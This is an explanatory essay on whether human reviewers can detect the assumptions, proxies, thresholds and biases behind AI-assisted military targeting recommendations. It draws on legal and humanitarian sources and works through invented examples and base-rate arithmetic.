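# How far human reviewers can see the assumptions and biases behind machine targeting recommendations

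## What a targeting recommendation is and who reviews it

A targeting recommendation is the output of a computer system that proposes a person, an object or a place as a target for attack, or that ranks such proposals. The system is a type of decision-support system, which analyses data and gives people findings, predictions or recommendations, while people keep the formal decision. Armed forces have used such software for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, mention tools that help air defence crews detect objects in the sky and tools that calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. These older systems follow rules that programmers wrote, and the same input always gives the same output. Many newer ones use machine learning, which derives rules from large sets of examples. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that the word "support"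 implies that the software strengthens human judgement, although in some reported uses it appears to weaken it.

A reviewer is anyone who must check a recommendation before an attack, whether an analyst, a targeting officer, a legal adviser or a commander. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to verify their targets, and US Department of Defense policy still requires humans to select every target, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026).

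### From sensor to approval screen

Targeting is staff work shared by many people. Defense One gives the journalist Shashank Joshi's description of the American process. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no-strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would entail. A plans directorate turns the database into a war plan, and the operations staff use that plan to write orders for the units that will carry out the strikes. Software can be used at almost any of these steps.

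An invented case shows the route a recommendation might take. An air force is watching a town behind enemy lines. A long shed stands in a walled yard at the edge of the town, and trucks come and go there at night. A drone crew keeps a camera on the yard, satellites take still images, and a signals unit logs the phones inside the walls.

In the first step, detection, a computer-vision model scans the video and draws a box around anything that resembles a vehicle, so the imagery analyst on shift looks at boxes instead of hours of film. In the next step, identification, the model compares each box with the patterns it learned in training and labels three trucks "missile transporter", with a confidence of 0.87. The analyst, who can confirm or reject the label, sees long shapes under the trucks' tarpaulins and confirms it.

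The software then searches the target database at those coordinates and finds a nine-year-old entry that reads "vehicle depot, military". The no-strike list has no entry for the site. A targeting officer combines the old entry and the new label in one file, and a ranking program places the yard fourth among the day's sixty candidates, because missiles count as valuable and trucks may leave. The program also proposes an aircraft and a bomb. The weaponeer checks the choice of bomb and estimates the damage to nearby houses.

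The commander and the legal adviser see an approval screen. It shows a still image with a labelled box, the database entry, the rank, the damage estimate and a paragraph written by a language model to connect them. Two buttons below these let them approve or refuse the recommendation.

Suppose a farm cooperative bought the yard six years ago and the trucks carry irrigation pipe. The imagery analyst saw the trucks but had no reason to ask how old the database entry was. The targeting officer saw the entry but assumed its label was correct. Each reviewer could have done the assigned task properly and still have passed the file on.

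The number of people along this route is falling. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to the assessment, about 20 people using Maven, the American targeting platform, matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

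Once activated, an autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish it from a decision-support system by how errors lead to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, the attack follows unless something prevents it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The safeguard is therefore that person's ability to challenge, correct or disregard the system's recommendation.

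In practice, the same machine can fall into either category. The Patriot, an American air defence missile system, has a manual mode and an "auto-fire" mode. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and the operator decides whether to engage it. In auto-fire mode, the system engages the target on its own. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine a system's category as much as its hardware does.

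The same blurring can happen with software used far from any missile launcher. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, describes a product that finds a target, judges its importance, simulates several ways of attacking it and delivers one plan. People used to make a judgement at each of those steps. Now a single person approves or refuses the plan, and in a sufficiently complex system this comes down to whether to trust the machine. Holland Michel also insists that a commander who does exactly what the software proposes has still made a decision. That is right as a matter of responsibility, but the decision is not a check on the software if the reviewer has no grounds for refusing the plan. In that case the outcome is the same as it would have been with an autonomous weapon.

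### What appears on the screen

The approval screen in the invented case mixed several kinds of output, and they give a reviewer different things to work with.

A **labelled object** is a box on an image with a name and often a confidence score attached. In Maven the boxes are yellow, and human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, according to CSIS. The reviewer can look at the image, but the score is harder to use. Holland Michel explains in the ICRC report that a confidence score reflects how closely the object matches patterns the system has encountered before, which makes it an imperfect guide to whether a particular label is correct. Its reliability depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of such outputs that are correct. In a well-calibrated system, about 87 of every 100 labels marked 0.87 are correct.

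A **score for a person** gives the reviewer nothing to look at. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through that the monitoring group Airwars published with the AI Now Institute, describes an army that rates residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy's forces and classes everyone at seven or above as a member. The system gives one man a seven and lists its evidence: social media posts, the share of his online contacts who serve in the opposing army, six phone calls to its members and three trips near one of its bases. The analyst has three minutes, cannot verify the machine translation of the posts, skips part of the list and confirms. The story is not evidence of what any army does, but it illustrates the problem, because each item on the list is itself the output of another program.

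When a recommendation is a **database entry brought forward**, the software has retrieved a record that a person made, perhaps years earlier, and may not have recognised anything itself. To judge the entry, the reviewer needs to know where the information came from, when it was gathered and who has changed it since. In 2026 an American missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Defense One reports, citing the Pentagon's preliminary findings, that the building had once belonged to the military base next door but had been fenced off from it since some time between 2013 and 2016, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that officials blamed human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. A reviewer would see the same outdated record whether a person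 or software had retrieved it.

The newest kind is a **language model's summary**. A former Maven technology chief, interviewed for a book that CSIS cites, said such models can take in thousands of detections and describe patterns over time. Accounts differ on how close these models come to recommending targets. Defense One reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, did not directly recommend targets in Maven and mainly helped to coordinate other modules. CSIS describes a demonstration by Palantir, which builds the platform, in which an assistant suggested next steps based on drone detections. In either case, the reviewer reads fluent text and has to ask which documents support each sentence and which ones the model left out.

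### Uncertainty, assumption and bias

Holland Michel uses three terms for what a reviewer needs to know about any of these outputs. His example, in Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, is an air defence display rule that marks an object in red as a potential incoming threat if it is travelling at more than 300 knots and heading towards you.

An uncertainty is something about the case that the system's data cannot settle. A radar track gives speed and heading within some margin of error, but it does not show who is aboard or what they intend. Some uncertainties come with a figure, but others, such as whether something exists that the sensors cannot detect, may be impossible to convey.

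An assumption is a rule that turns raw data into a claim about the world, as when somebody decides that a measured speed indicates a threat. Every system of this kind needs assumptions, because without them the reviewer would see only columns of numbers. In the 300-knot case, a programmer wrote the assumption down, and a reviewer who asks can read it. A machine-learning system can learn much the same rule from examples. If enough of the objects that people labelled "incoming threat" in the training data were flying faster than 300 knots in a particular direction, the system will probably give that label to similar objects, even though nobody wrote that rule into the code. The ICRC report treats each of the millions of parameters in such a model, the numbers that training adjusts, as a kind of assumption.

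Bias here means a systematic difference between the conditions for which developers built or trained a system and the conditions in which people use it. This includes prejudice against a group of people but is broader. For example, a rule that marks any aircraft flying faster than 300 knots towards a military installation as a threat may work well in airspace closed to civil traffic. In mixed airspace, it will repeatedly mark airliners as threats without any malfunction, because airliners often exceed 300 knots and sometimes fly towards military installations.

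The same assumption can be harmless in one place and deadly in another, and Holland Michel concludes in Just Security that no system is free of bias in every context. He proposes limiting each system to settings where its biases are less likely to matter. He also wants the person at the display to keep the assumption in mind with every red dot, which is a demanding task.

### Three things that go by the name of transparency

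Militaries, developers and critics all call for transparency, and they may mean quite different things by it.

They may mean openness about how developers built the system, including the data they chose, the categories they used and the tests they ran. For the yard at the edge of town, this could reveal that the training images contained hardly any farm vehicles. It would not tell the commander whether that gap had affected the recommendation about these three trucks. Even the developers may not know exactly what the training data contains because there can be so much of it, a problem the ICRC report notes for large language models in particular.

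They may mean an explanation of one output. For example, a display might highlight the part of the image that raised the score, or list the phone calls that counted against a man. This is closer to what a reviewer wants when deciding. But designers have struggled to make explanations simple enough to grasp without leaving out too much. An explanation of why the model labelled one truck as it did also doesn't show how often the model mislabels trucks.

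Or they may mean knowing the system's track record, including how often it has been right, on which kinds of target and under what conditions. A person can work with an opaque machine on this basis, and Nathan Gabriel Wood compares this to the way a handler works with a trained animal. The record helps only to the extent that the present case resembles past ones. In the ICRC report, Holland Michel imagines a series of recommended strikes that harm no civilians, although nobody in the chain of command understands the system. He argues that this record alone cannot prove that the people involved met their legal obligations.

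A force could have any one of these without the other two. It might publish its training data but no error rates, or have excellent error rates but no explanation of why the system produced a particular output. Either would count as transparency under some definition, but in each case the commander looking at the yard would lack different information.

### What it means to catch an error

Holland Michel objects to the phrase "the machine got it wrong" because he does not want blame to shift from people to equipment. He argues in Just Security that software does what its code and data dictate unless it has malfunctioned or been attacked, and that the error belongs to the humans who act on its output. A recommendation can still be factually wrong, for example if the trucks it identifies as a military target are carrying irrigation pipe. A reviewer has to catch these errors, and also recommendations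 that are accurate but do not justify an attack, as when a system correctly identifies an enemy soldier who is too badly wounded to fight.

Reviewers can miss the assumptions and biases behind a recommendation in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs, and researchers measure it by how many a reviewer accepts. The two differ, although people often treat them as one. The commander in the invented case could over-rely without any automation bias because nothing on the screen contradicted the recommendation. Training might help a reviewer who ignores a warning, but not one who never received a warning.

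General suspicion does not solve the problem either. According to the ICRC report, after even one faulty output, operators become more likely to disregard later ones that are correct, and one of those might be a warning that civilians are present. A reviewer who rejects half of all recommendations will stop some bad strikes by luck. Reviewers need to tell bad recommendations from good ones in the time available and with the information on the screen, so the evidence needs to show whether they can notice when a recommendation is wrong.

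## Analysis: how assumptions enter a recommendation and why they stay hidden

Developers and intelligence staff make the important choices long before the file on the yard at the edge of town reaches the commander. They choose what data to collect, how to label it, which categories to use and which measurable features will represent a person or an object. They also choose what to reward in training, where to set the threshold for a flag and how to combine sources. Each choice contains an assumption, and if the assumption is wrong, it harms particular people.

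### Collecting and labelling the data

Sensors cover some places more than others, and they record only certain properties. In an example from Just Security, an infrared satellite does not register colour, which matters if colour distinguishes a civilian truck from a military one. Anyone who trains a model on such data assumes that it fairly represents what is there.

*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) explains that this can be false even when every record is accurate. Suppose a dataset correctly lists the militant cells an army has struck in a region. If the army watched some districts more closely than others, it will have found more cells there, and a model trained on the list will rate those districts as more dangerous. The ICRC report adds that the effect grows if the army feeds the model's detections back in as new data. The false alarms fall on residents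 of the watched districts. The reviewer sees a cluster of detections on a map, but not the hours of surveillance that produced it.

Someone then has to label the data. A person who labels overhead images of trucks may have only the same overhead view that the model gets, so the label is a judgement, but training treats it as a fact. Labels on military data can rarely be checked. The ICRC report notes that intelligence often relies on supposition to fill gaps, and describes an airstrike in Gaza in December 2008 that decision makers approved after mistaking civilians' oxygen tanks for rockets. If developers put footage like that into a training set under its original label, the model would learn the mistake and endanger anyone carrying a long metal cylinder. A later reviewer would see the word "rocket" and a confidence score, but not who had labelled the examples, what instructions they had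 or how often a second person disagreed.

### Categories and stand-ins

A recognition model can assign only the categories its developers gave it. Many models divide their score among a fixed list, so an object that belongs to none of the categories still receives one of them. If the list is "missile transporter", "fuel tanker" and "passenger car", a truck loaded with irrigation pipe will be labelled as one of the three. A category can also be too narrow. Blanchard and Bruun describe software that identifies protected buildings by treating Western architecture, such as the typical shape of a church, as representative of all civilian objects. The people at risk are those whose buildings, vehicles or condition have no proper category. The reviewer normally sees the highest-scoring label but not the list it came from.

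Some of the categories that matter most in law are hard to express as numbers. Whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities, for example, is a judgment reasoned in words that depends on circumstances. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, argues in a policy note that targeting software challenges this kind of reasoning because it relies on quantification. A ranking program needs a number for the military value of a target, and somebody has to supply it. The yard's fourth place among sixty candidates rests on such numbers, but the screen shows only the rank.

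Nobody can measure hostile intent or membership of an armed group directly, so developers use proxies, measurable features that stand in for them. The number of calls between two phones is a fact, but, as the ICRC report points out, inferring an organisational link from it requires an assumption about what the calls mean and another that each phone has only one user. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, imagine a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers depend on them.

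Civilians may behave in ways that a system treats as signs of militancy, sometimes because of the war itself. According to reporting that Holland Michel cites in Just Security, frequent changes of phone number, combined with other indicators, have helped to mark people in Gaza as combatants. Civilians there often change numbers because they lose their phones or because military operations cut off their service. Holland Michel also notes that road crews in some countries dig at night because it is cooler, and that insurgents planting a bomb might dig at night too. An American analysis system called SKYNET gave a well-known journalist a higher probability of belonging to Al Qaeda than it gave many actual members, based on his location and phone use.

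A screen that lists the proxies is more useful than one that gives a bare score. A reviewer who knows the district can read "changed number three times" and object. But the entry doesn't show how many ordinary residents have done the same, so the reviewer can't tell whether the changes are suspicious.

### Rewards, thresholds and base rates

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, and developers decide how much each kind of error counts. Suppose one person in a hundred in the data belongs to an armed group. A model that flags nobody is then right 99% of the time, so developers will want a missed member to count for more than a false alarm. By choosing that weight, they decide how many civilians may come under suspicion for each member found, though this decision may appear in the code as a single number.

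An average score can also hide a model's failure on a whole group. If wheelchair users make up one in 200 of the people in the test footage, a model that misses all of them and finds everybody else scores 99.5%. Planning software can hide its assumptions in a similar way. The ICRC report describes a tool that puts speed above all other factors, even though reducing the risk to civilians would be the right aim if any are present. The reviewer sees the tool's proposal as the best option, with no indication that it was chosen for speed.

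The threshold is the score at which software flags a person as a suspected fighter. Lowering it finds more fighters but also flags more civilians. The ICRC report cites anonymous Israeli intelligence officials who told the Guardian that such a change made it easier for an algorithm to class people as members of a combatant group in the first weeks of the war in Gaza in 2023. A person flagged under the lower threshold could look the same on a reviewer's screen as one flagged under the higher threshold.

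How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on the base rate, the share of true cases in the population searched. A hypothetical system might search 100,000 people, detect 90% of the members of an armed group and wrongly flag 5% of everyone else.

| Members among 100,000 people | Members flagged | Others flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 | 15% |
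| 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,750 | 9,250 | 49% |

The software, its settings and the individual file on the screen are the same in both rows, but a reviewer who confirms every flag will be wrong more than five times out of six in the first row and about half the time in the second. If the supplier had tested the same software on 1,000 members and 1,000 other people, 900 of 950 flags would have been right, and the supplier could honestly report that 95% of its flags were correct.

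Headquarters could try to estimate the number of members from the total number of flags. With these error rates the system produces 5,000 flags plus 0.85 for each member in the population, so 5,850 flags imply 1,000 members. This works only if the error rates from testing still hold. If the false-alarm rate in this town is 6%, the system will flag 6,840 people, and headquarters will conclude that there are about 2,165 members when there are 1,000. A reviewer looking at one file doesn't see the total, so they can't make this estimate.

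### Combining sources

In the file on the yard, the image label and the old database entry seemed to support each other. Combining sources, whether by software or by hand, requires assuming that they describe the same thing at the same time and that each adds something new. The first assumption can fail for reasons as simple as imprecise coordinates. According to the ICRC report, American forces early in the Iraq War often located targets using coordinates that were accurate only to within 100 metres. Software that matches such coordinates to a building may select the house next to the intended one.

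The second assumption is harder to check. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 100 belong to an armed group. An indicator appears in half of the members and 5% of everyone else, so it is ten times as common among members. It picks out 50 members and 495 others, so about 9% of the people it picks out are members.

If a second indicator has the same rates and is independent of the first among members and among non-members, half of the 50 members and one in twenty of the 495 others will show it too. That leaves 25 members and about 25 others, so the chance that any one of them is a member rises to about 50%. But both indicators might come from the same call log, one entered as "contact with a known member" and the other as "high network score". If everyone who shows the first therefore also shows the second, there are still 50 members and 495 others, and the chance is still 9%.

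The same calculation is shorter in odds, where a 1% chance is 1 to 99. Two independent indicators each multiply the odds by ten, giving 100 to 99. One indicator counted twice should multiply them by ten only once, giving 10 to 99. Real sources often partly overlap. If the second indicator is only twice as likely for a member as for a non-member once the first is known, the odds are 20 to 99, or about 17%.

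The error affects people with one suspicious connection that several databases have recorded. In the fictional Airwars case, the evidence against the man included his online contacts and his phone calls. Both could reflect the same friendship, but the screen would still list them as two pieces of evidence.

### Who bears the errors

Researchers use "bias" in two senses, which Blanchard and Bruun call neutral and value-laden. In the neutral sense, it is any skew towards a characteristic, environment or behaviour, so a self-driving car trained on data from London is biased because it drives better in London. In the value-laden sense, it is a systematic skew that treats some groups of people unfairly. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that states should define bias in terms of unfairness, because that is the concern states have raised. The neutral sense is more useful to a reviewer, since a shortage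 of farm vehicles in the training data can get people killed even if nobody is prejudiced against farmers. However, the neutral sense directs attention to overall performance, which can look good while one group suffers most of the errors.

Blanchard and Bruun trace bias to three sources, which cover the choices described so far. Society's existing inequalities affect whom armies watch and what ends up in the data. Developers add bias through labels, proxies and measures of success. Bias also arises in use, when an army takes a system trained on rural areas into a city, or when a system that keeps learning picks up its operators' preferences. Even small changes in how people collect data can matter, as with a US Air Force targeting model whose success rate turned out to be nearer 25% than 90%.

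Assumptions about sex can distort a recommendation in opposite ways. If developers use sex and age as proxies for combatant status, men of fighting age become suspects by default. If they take the male body as the standard when estimating a weapon's effects, they may misjudge the harm to women and children. If everyone in the training data walks, software that looks for civilians near a target may not detect someone in a wheelchair. Software that infers status from behaviour may also misread local customs. Bruun and Bo point out that men with rifles may be hunting or celebrating, and that software looking for temporary command centres may mistake a peaceful religious gathering for one.

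Bruun and Bo divide the resulting harm into harm to civilians whom a system mistakes for threats and harm to civilians whom it fails to detect. A reviewer can question the label on a civilian wrongly identified as a fighter, because that person appears on the screen. But a civilian whom the software misses only lowers the estimate of expected harm, so the commander sees a smaller number and has nothing to question.

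These accounts explain how harm could happen but cannot show how often it does. Blanchard and Bruun drew on literature, consultations and interviews, and describe the humanitarian effects of military AI bias as relatively underexplored. The documented cases they cite are civilian, such as facial recognition that works less well on darker skin. Bruun and Bo's post summarises SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, which is based on an expert workshop and interviews.

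### Why the choices stay hidden

Some rules are hidden because nobody wrote them, and the supplier may be no more able to list them than the reviewer is. The ICRC report's civilian example is an Amazon recruitment tool, trained on records in which men were more likely to be hired, that marked down résumés containing words related to women. Deleting sensitive fields from the data does not reliably fix this. Blanchard and Bruun note that models can find patterns in the remaining data that developers are unlikely to notice. Inspecting the code wouldn't help much either, so finding such a rule requires testing the model on cases chosen to reveal it.

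Software hides other choices when it combines many steps into one output. A program might mark a vehicle as hostile because it is driving unusually, has come from a certain area and has appeared soon after an attack nearby. Each condition contains an assumption, but the reviewer sees only one red mark. Uncertainty also accumulates across steps. If four steps are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will be right only about 66% of the time, even if the screen shows 90% for the last step.

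Designers could display every step, but the ICRC report warns that too much detail can overload decision makers and make their decisions worse. Their choice of what to display also affects reviewers' decisions. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that the framing of a recommendation can predispose people to accept it, even when the decision remains entirely theirs.

Missing data is harder to detect than a wrong label, because an example that nobody collected leaves no trace in the output. Holland Michel asks in Just Security how many children holding sticks, if any, were in the training data of a system that mistakes a stick for a gun. A reviewer couldn't answer that with a better display or a more careful reading of the file. It takes someone with outside knowledge, such as an officer who has seen how farmers in the area move pipe, to notice the gap.

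Secrecy and commercial ownership hide information that some people have. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) lists commercial sensitivities among the obstacles to responsible buying, along with the opacity of some systems and the technical knowledge a military needs to assess a supplier's claims. The public knows even less. *Stop Saying "AI"* reports that little is known about exactly what Palantir's AI-equipped Titan targeting truck does, although the company recently delivered two to the US Army. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to immediately disclose the role of AI in their use of force, and to stop basing targeting decisions on it until they have safeguards in place.

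Secrecy from the public is weak evidence about what reviewers can see, because an officer with the right clearance may know things that journalists do not. But it prevents outsiders from finding out whether that officer knows enough. Secrecy is the only one of the four causes of concealment that an order or a contract could remove.

### Whether anyone can "debias" a system

Holland Michel thinks no system is free of bias in every context, so he tells readers in Just Security not to believe anyone who claims that AI systems can be "debiased". His view is almost true by his definition of bias, because one can always name a place that differs from the training data. But a system need not have a harmful bias everywhere an army uses it. A model that recognises one type of tank in an empty desert may have no bias there that matters. Bruun and Bo also see little risk in attacks on clearly identifiable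 military objects in areas without civilians.

The base-rate example gives a stronger reason for doubt. Suppose the two rows of the table describe two districts searched with the same software. Civilians in both have the same 5% chance of being falsely flagged, which seems fair, but a flag is right 15% of the time in the first district and 49% in the second. If a reviewer treats all flags alike, a larger share of the approvals will be mistakes in the first district. Developers could raise the threshold there until its flags were as reliable as those in the second, but this would require a false-flag rate below 1%. Civilians in the second district would then be more than five times as likely to be falsely flagged as those in the first.

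No setting gives both districts the same detection rate, the same false-alarm rate and equally reliable flags, unless their base rates match or the software never raises a false alarm. Somebody has to decide which inequality to accept, and therefore who bears the risk. Better engineering can reduce the problem, but somebody still has to make that choice.

More data helps, but *Bytes and Battles*, a paper on data governance for military AI, notes that relevant training and test data is difficult to find or create. Representing a local population well also requires more information about it, and Bruun and Bo warn that collecting this information could expand surveillance and infringe on privacy. A system that passes its tests can become biased later, as enemies change tactics and civilians change their habits. According to the ICRC report, this shift is gradual, and operators may not notice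 it until after it has caused harm.

Holland Michel is therefore right that no army should treat a system as permanently "debiased", but that is no reason to stop reducing particular biases. Bruun and Bo think it nearly impossible to eliminate every bias and still want states to mitigate them. Holland Michel's remedy, limiting each system to settings where its biases matter less, requires close knowledge of both the system and the place. According to the ICRC report, militaries rarely have a complete picture of where they will use a system, because the information is often classified, hard to collect or nonexistent.

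### What records could reveal

Some of that knowledge could come from documents that developers write while they still remember what they did. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset, like an electronic component, come with a datasheet describing its purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists the questions in more detail, including whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, who collected the data, how they cleaned and labelled it, and whether its composition affects future uses.

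Model cards serve the same purpose for trained models, describing their intended uses and test results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset without a datasheet. It also recommends that the datasheet explain processing decisions, including what filled-in values now mean, so that the next user does not have to reconstruct them.

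Neither document covers the individual case. Covering it would require each item in a target file to have fields for its source, its date and the people who changed it. The table matches each choice with the record most likely to reveal it.

| Choice | Record that could expose it | What the record may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Datasheet: places, dates, sensors | People and places that nobody thought to list |
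| Labelling | Datasheet: labellers, instructions, disagreements | Whether the labels are true |
| Categories | Model card: full list of labels | How the model handles objects outside the list |
| Features | Model card: inputs and known proxies | Rules the model learned from those inputs |
| Training reward | Model card: error weights, results by group | Results for groups that nobody tested |
| Threshold | Dated log of settings | The base rate in the area being searched |
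| Combination | Provenance fields: source, date, edits | A common origin earlier than the first recorded source |

Provenance fields would help most with the shared call log, because the same source would appear twice. They would not help if two agencies each copied a rumour from a third agency and entered it under their own names. A date beside an old entry, such as the one for the school in Minab, would show how old the entry was but not that the building had changed use.

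Dataset documentation tends to omit the information a reviewer would need most. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) examined 100 popular public datasets, 25 from each of four repositories, and checked whether each download page contained particular pieces of information. Of these pages, 95% described earlier uses of the dataset and 90% gave the number of entries. Only 39% explained how the makers had sampled, cleaned or labelled the data, 19% gave the period of collection, and 2% named uses to avoid. None included an analysis of how the dataset might affect the people it described.

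These were public datasets, most of them not about people, and the researchers checked whether information was present, not whether it was correct. The figures therefore cannot show what armed forces keep in their own files, but they do show what makers leave out when they are free to choose. The repository also made a large difference to what was documented. Two repositories had a place for links to papers or systems that used a dataset, and such links appeared for every dataset in one and for 92% in the other. No dataset in the other two repositories had them.

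A military buyer can create the same pressure through a contract. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, testing protocols and documentation. They emphasize the contracting stage because it determines what the supplier must deliver and prove. Procurement staff would then have time to read a datasheet and ask why it listed no farm vehicles, but the commander viewing the yard on screen would need an answer short enough to use before deciding.

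## Legal and philosophical argument: what a reviewer needs to know

The main treaty rules on attacks predate modern machine learning, and none specifies how well a commander must understand a computer. Lawyers and philosophers have to work that out from general rules about verifying targets, judging commanders and approving new weapons.

### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the duty likely to be customary law too, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

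"Feasible" usually means practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf reads this to mean that a force must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. Suppose a slower version of a system's software would halve its errors. If two in ten recommendations were wrong, the slower version would make 100 fewer mistakes over 1,000 recommendations. If only one in 100 were wrong, it would make five fewer. On this reading, the law could require the slower version in the first case but not in the second.

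Nobody can make this comparison without knowing how often the system is wrong, so Wolf treats finding that out as the first possible precaution. This requires a track record, which an explanation of a single output can't provide. The record also has to be relevant to the place where the system is used, because the share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate there.

Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage where an error could enter. He imagines a force that carefully gathers evidence and correctly concludes that a factory is a military objective, but then orders its pilots to fly too high to tell it from similar civilian factories. If the duty covered only the first judgement, the force could lawfully be careless afterwards and bomb the wrong factory. By the same reasoning, the duty covers the decision to use software at all, the choice of proxies and the setting of the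 threshold. A supplier's engineers may make some of these choices, but they hardly count as people who "plan or decide upon an attack", so the force that adopts the software has to find out what they chose.

At the final stage, Wolf sees two ways for a reviewer to catch an error. The reviewer can look at some of the system's data and ask whether the result seems right, although Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the whole calculation in the time available. Or the reviewer can apply a criterion that the software has not used. Wolf's example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rates Gaza's residents on how likely they are to be militants. According to *+972 Magazine*, reviewers checked only that the person was male. Wolf uses this disputed report as an illustration, without vouching for it.

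The value of checking a target's sex depends on the kind of mistakes the software makes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and 20 of those 200 name women. Removing the 20 leaves 180 errors among 980 recommendations, which lowers the error rate from 20% to about 18%. To choose a better check, the reviewer would have to know what the other 180 wrongly recommended people had in common.

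### What a reasonable commander would know

The law judges commanders by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time, not with hindsight. This protects officers who make honest mistakes in bad conditions, but they are also expected to look for information they could get.

This standard works poorly for opaque software. If nobody can explain why a model gave a man a high score, the explanation is not reasonably available, and it is hard to blame the commander for lacking it. A commander might even be safer from blame with an opaque system than with one that showed its weak evidence.

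Human Rights Watch argues that a force should not be able to create time pressure by choosing a fast, AI-enabled method and then cite that pressure as a reason for skipping precautions. The same argument could apply to opacity, since the force also chose the opaque system. The force might reply that it chose the system because it is more accurate, which also protects civilians, and this would be a good answer if the force had measured the accuracy.

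The standard also works better for one attack than for thousands. The law may excuse a single wrong strike as an honest mistake if the review was reasonable. But if a force knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong, and its reviewers approve all 1,000 they receive, it can expect about 100 wrong strikes without knowing which they will be. Each commander may still have acted reasonably on the file they saw. Wolf notes that an extremely high error rate, if reviewers do not correct it, may make the whole method indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. The treaties set no threshold for that rate, and a commander who sees one file at a time cannot tell how high it is.

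### Reviewing the software before use

Article 36 of the same Protocol applies before any attack. A state that develops or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The lawyers who do this need to know how the system behaves across the conditions in which the force expects to use it, but not why it produces any particular recommendation.

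It is less clear that targeting software falls under the article. A program that ranks trucks does not fire anything, but an army that chooses its targets with it has arguably changed its method of warfare. In their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon require legal review of these systems.

Even a mandatory legal review is only as reliable as the testing behind it. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that conventional software will behave as specified, but Human Rights Watch explains that these methods are difficult to apply to AI. Testers rely mainly on simulations and trials, which give a partial picture, and data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. Engineers who cannot tell how a system reached an output may also struggle to find the source of a failure during testing. A review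 covers only the version tested, so its conclusion may no longer hold if the supplier later retrains the model.

### The argument that reviewers need reasons

In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that commanders need to understand the basis of a recommendation. He starts from the role of explanations in law. Police officers must give evidence to justify an arrest, and judges write opinions to justify their rulings. The legality of an attack in war also often depends on the explanation the state gives for it.

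Sullivan then applies this to the rules on targeting. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under a US Navy handbook, combatants must honestly determine whether a civilian is doing so from all the relevant facts available. A commander can hardly do that without knowing which facts led to the machine's output. It is also difficult to verify a target without knowing what information made it a target and how the system weighed that information. Attackers must also take constant care to spare civilians. Sullivan argues that this requires the commander to know how the system first assessed civilian harm, since the situation may have changed.

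He traces opacity to deliberate concealment, a lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between neural networks and human thought. A security clearance can help with concealment, and training with technical knowledge. But even an expert with full access would still face the mismatch, because the model's calculation may run through millions of operations that don't correspond to any reason a person would recognise.

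Sullivan's argument is most persuasive when the recommendation is the only evidence. It is weaker for the yard on the edge of town, where the commander could ask for a lower drone pass or find out who owns the land now. If the new pictures showed irrigation pipe, nobody would need to know why the model had labelled the trucks "missile transporter". Police can similarly check an anonymous tip against other evidence without learning why the caller rang. A score for a person is harder to check this way, because a photograph can't show that someone belongs to an armed group. Without other intelligence, the reviewer must either know what the score is based on or trust the system's track record.

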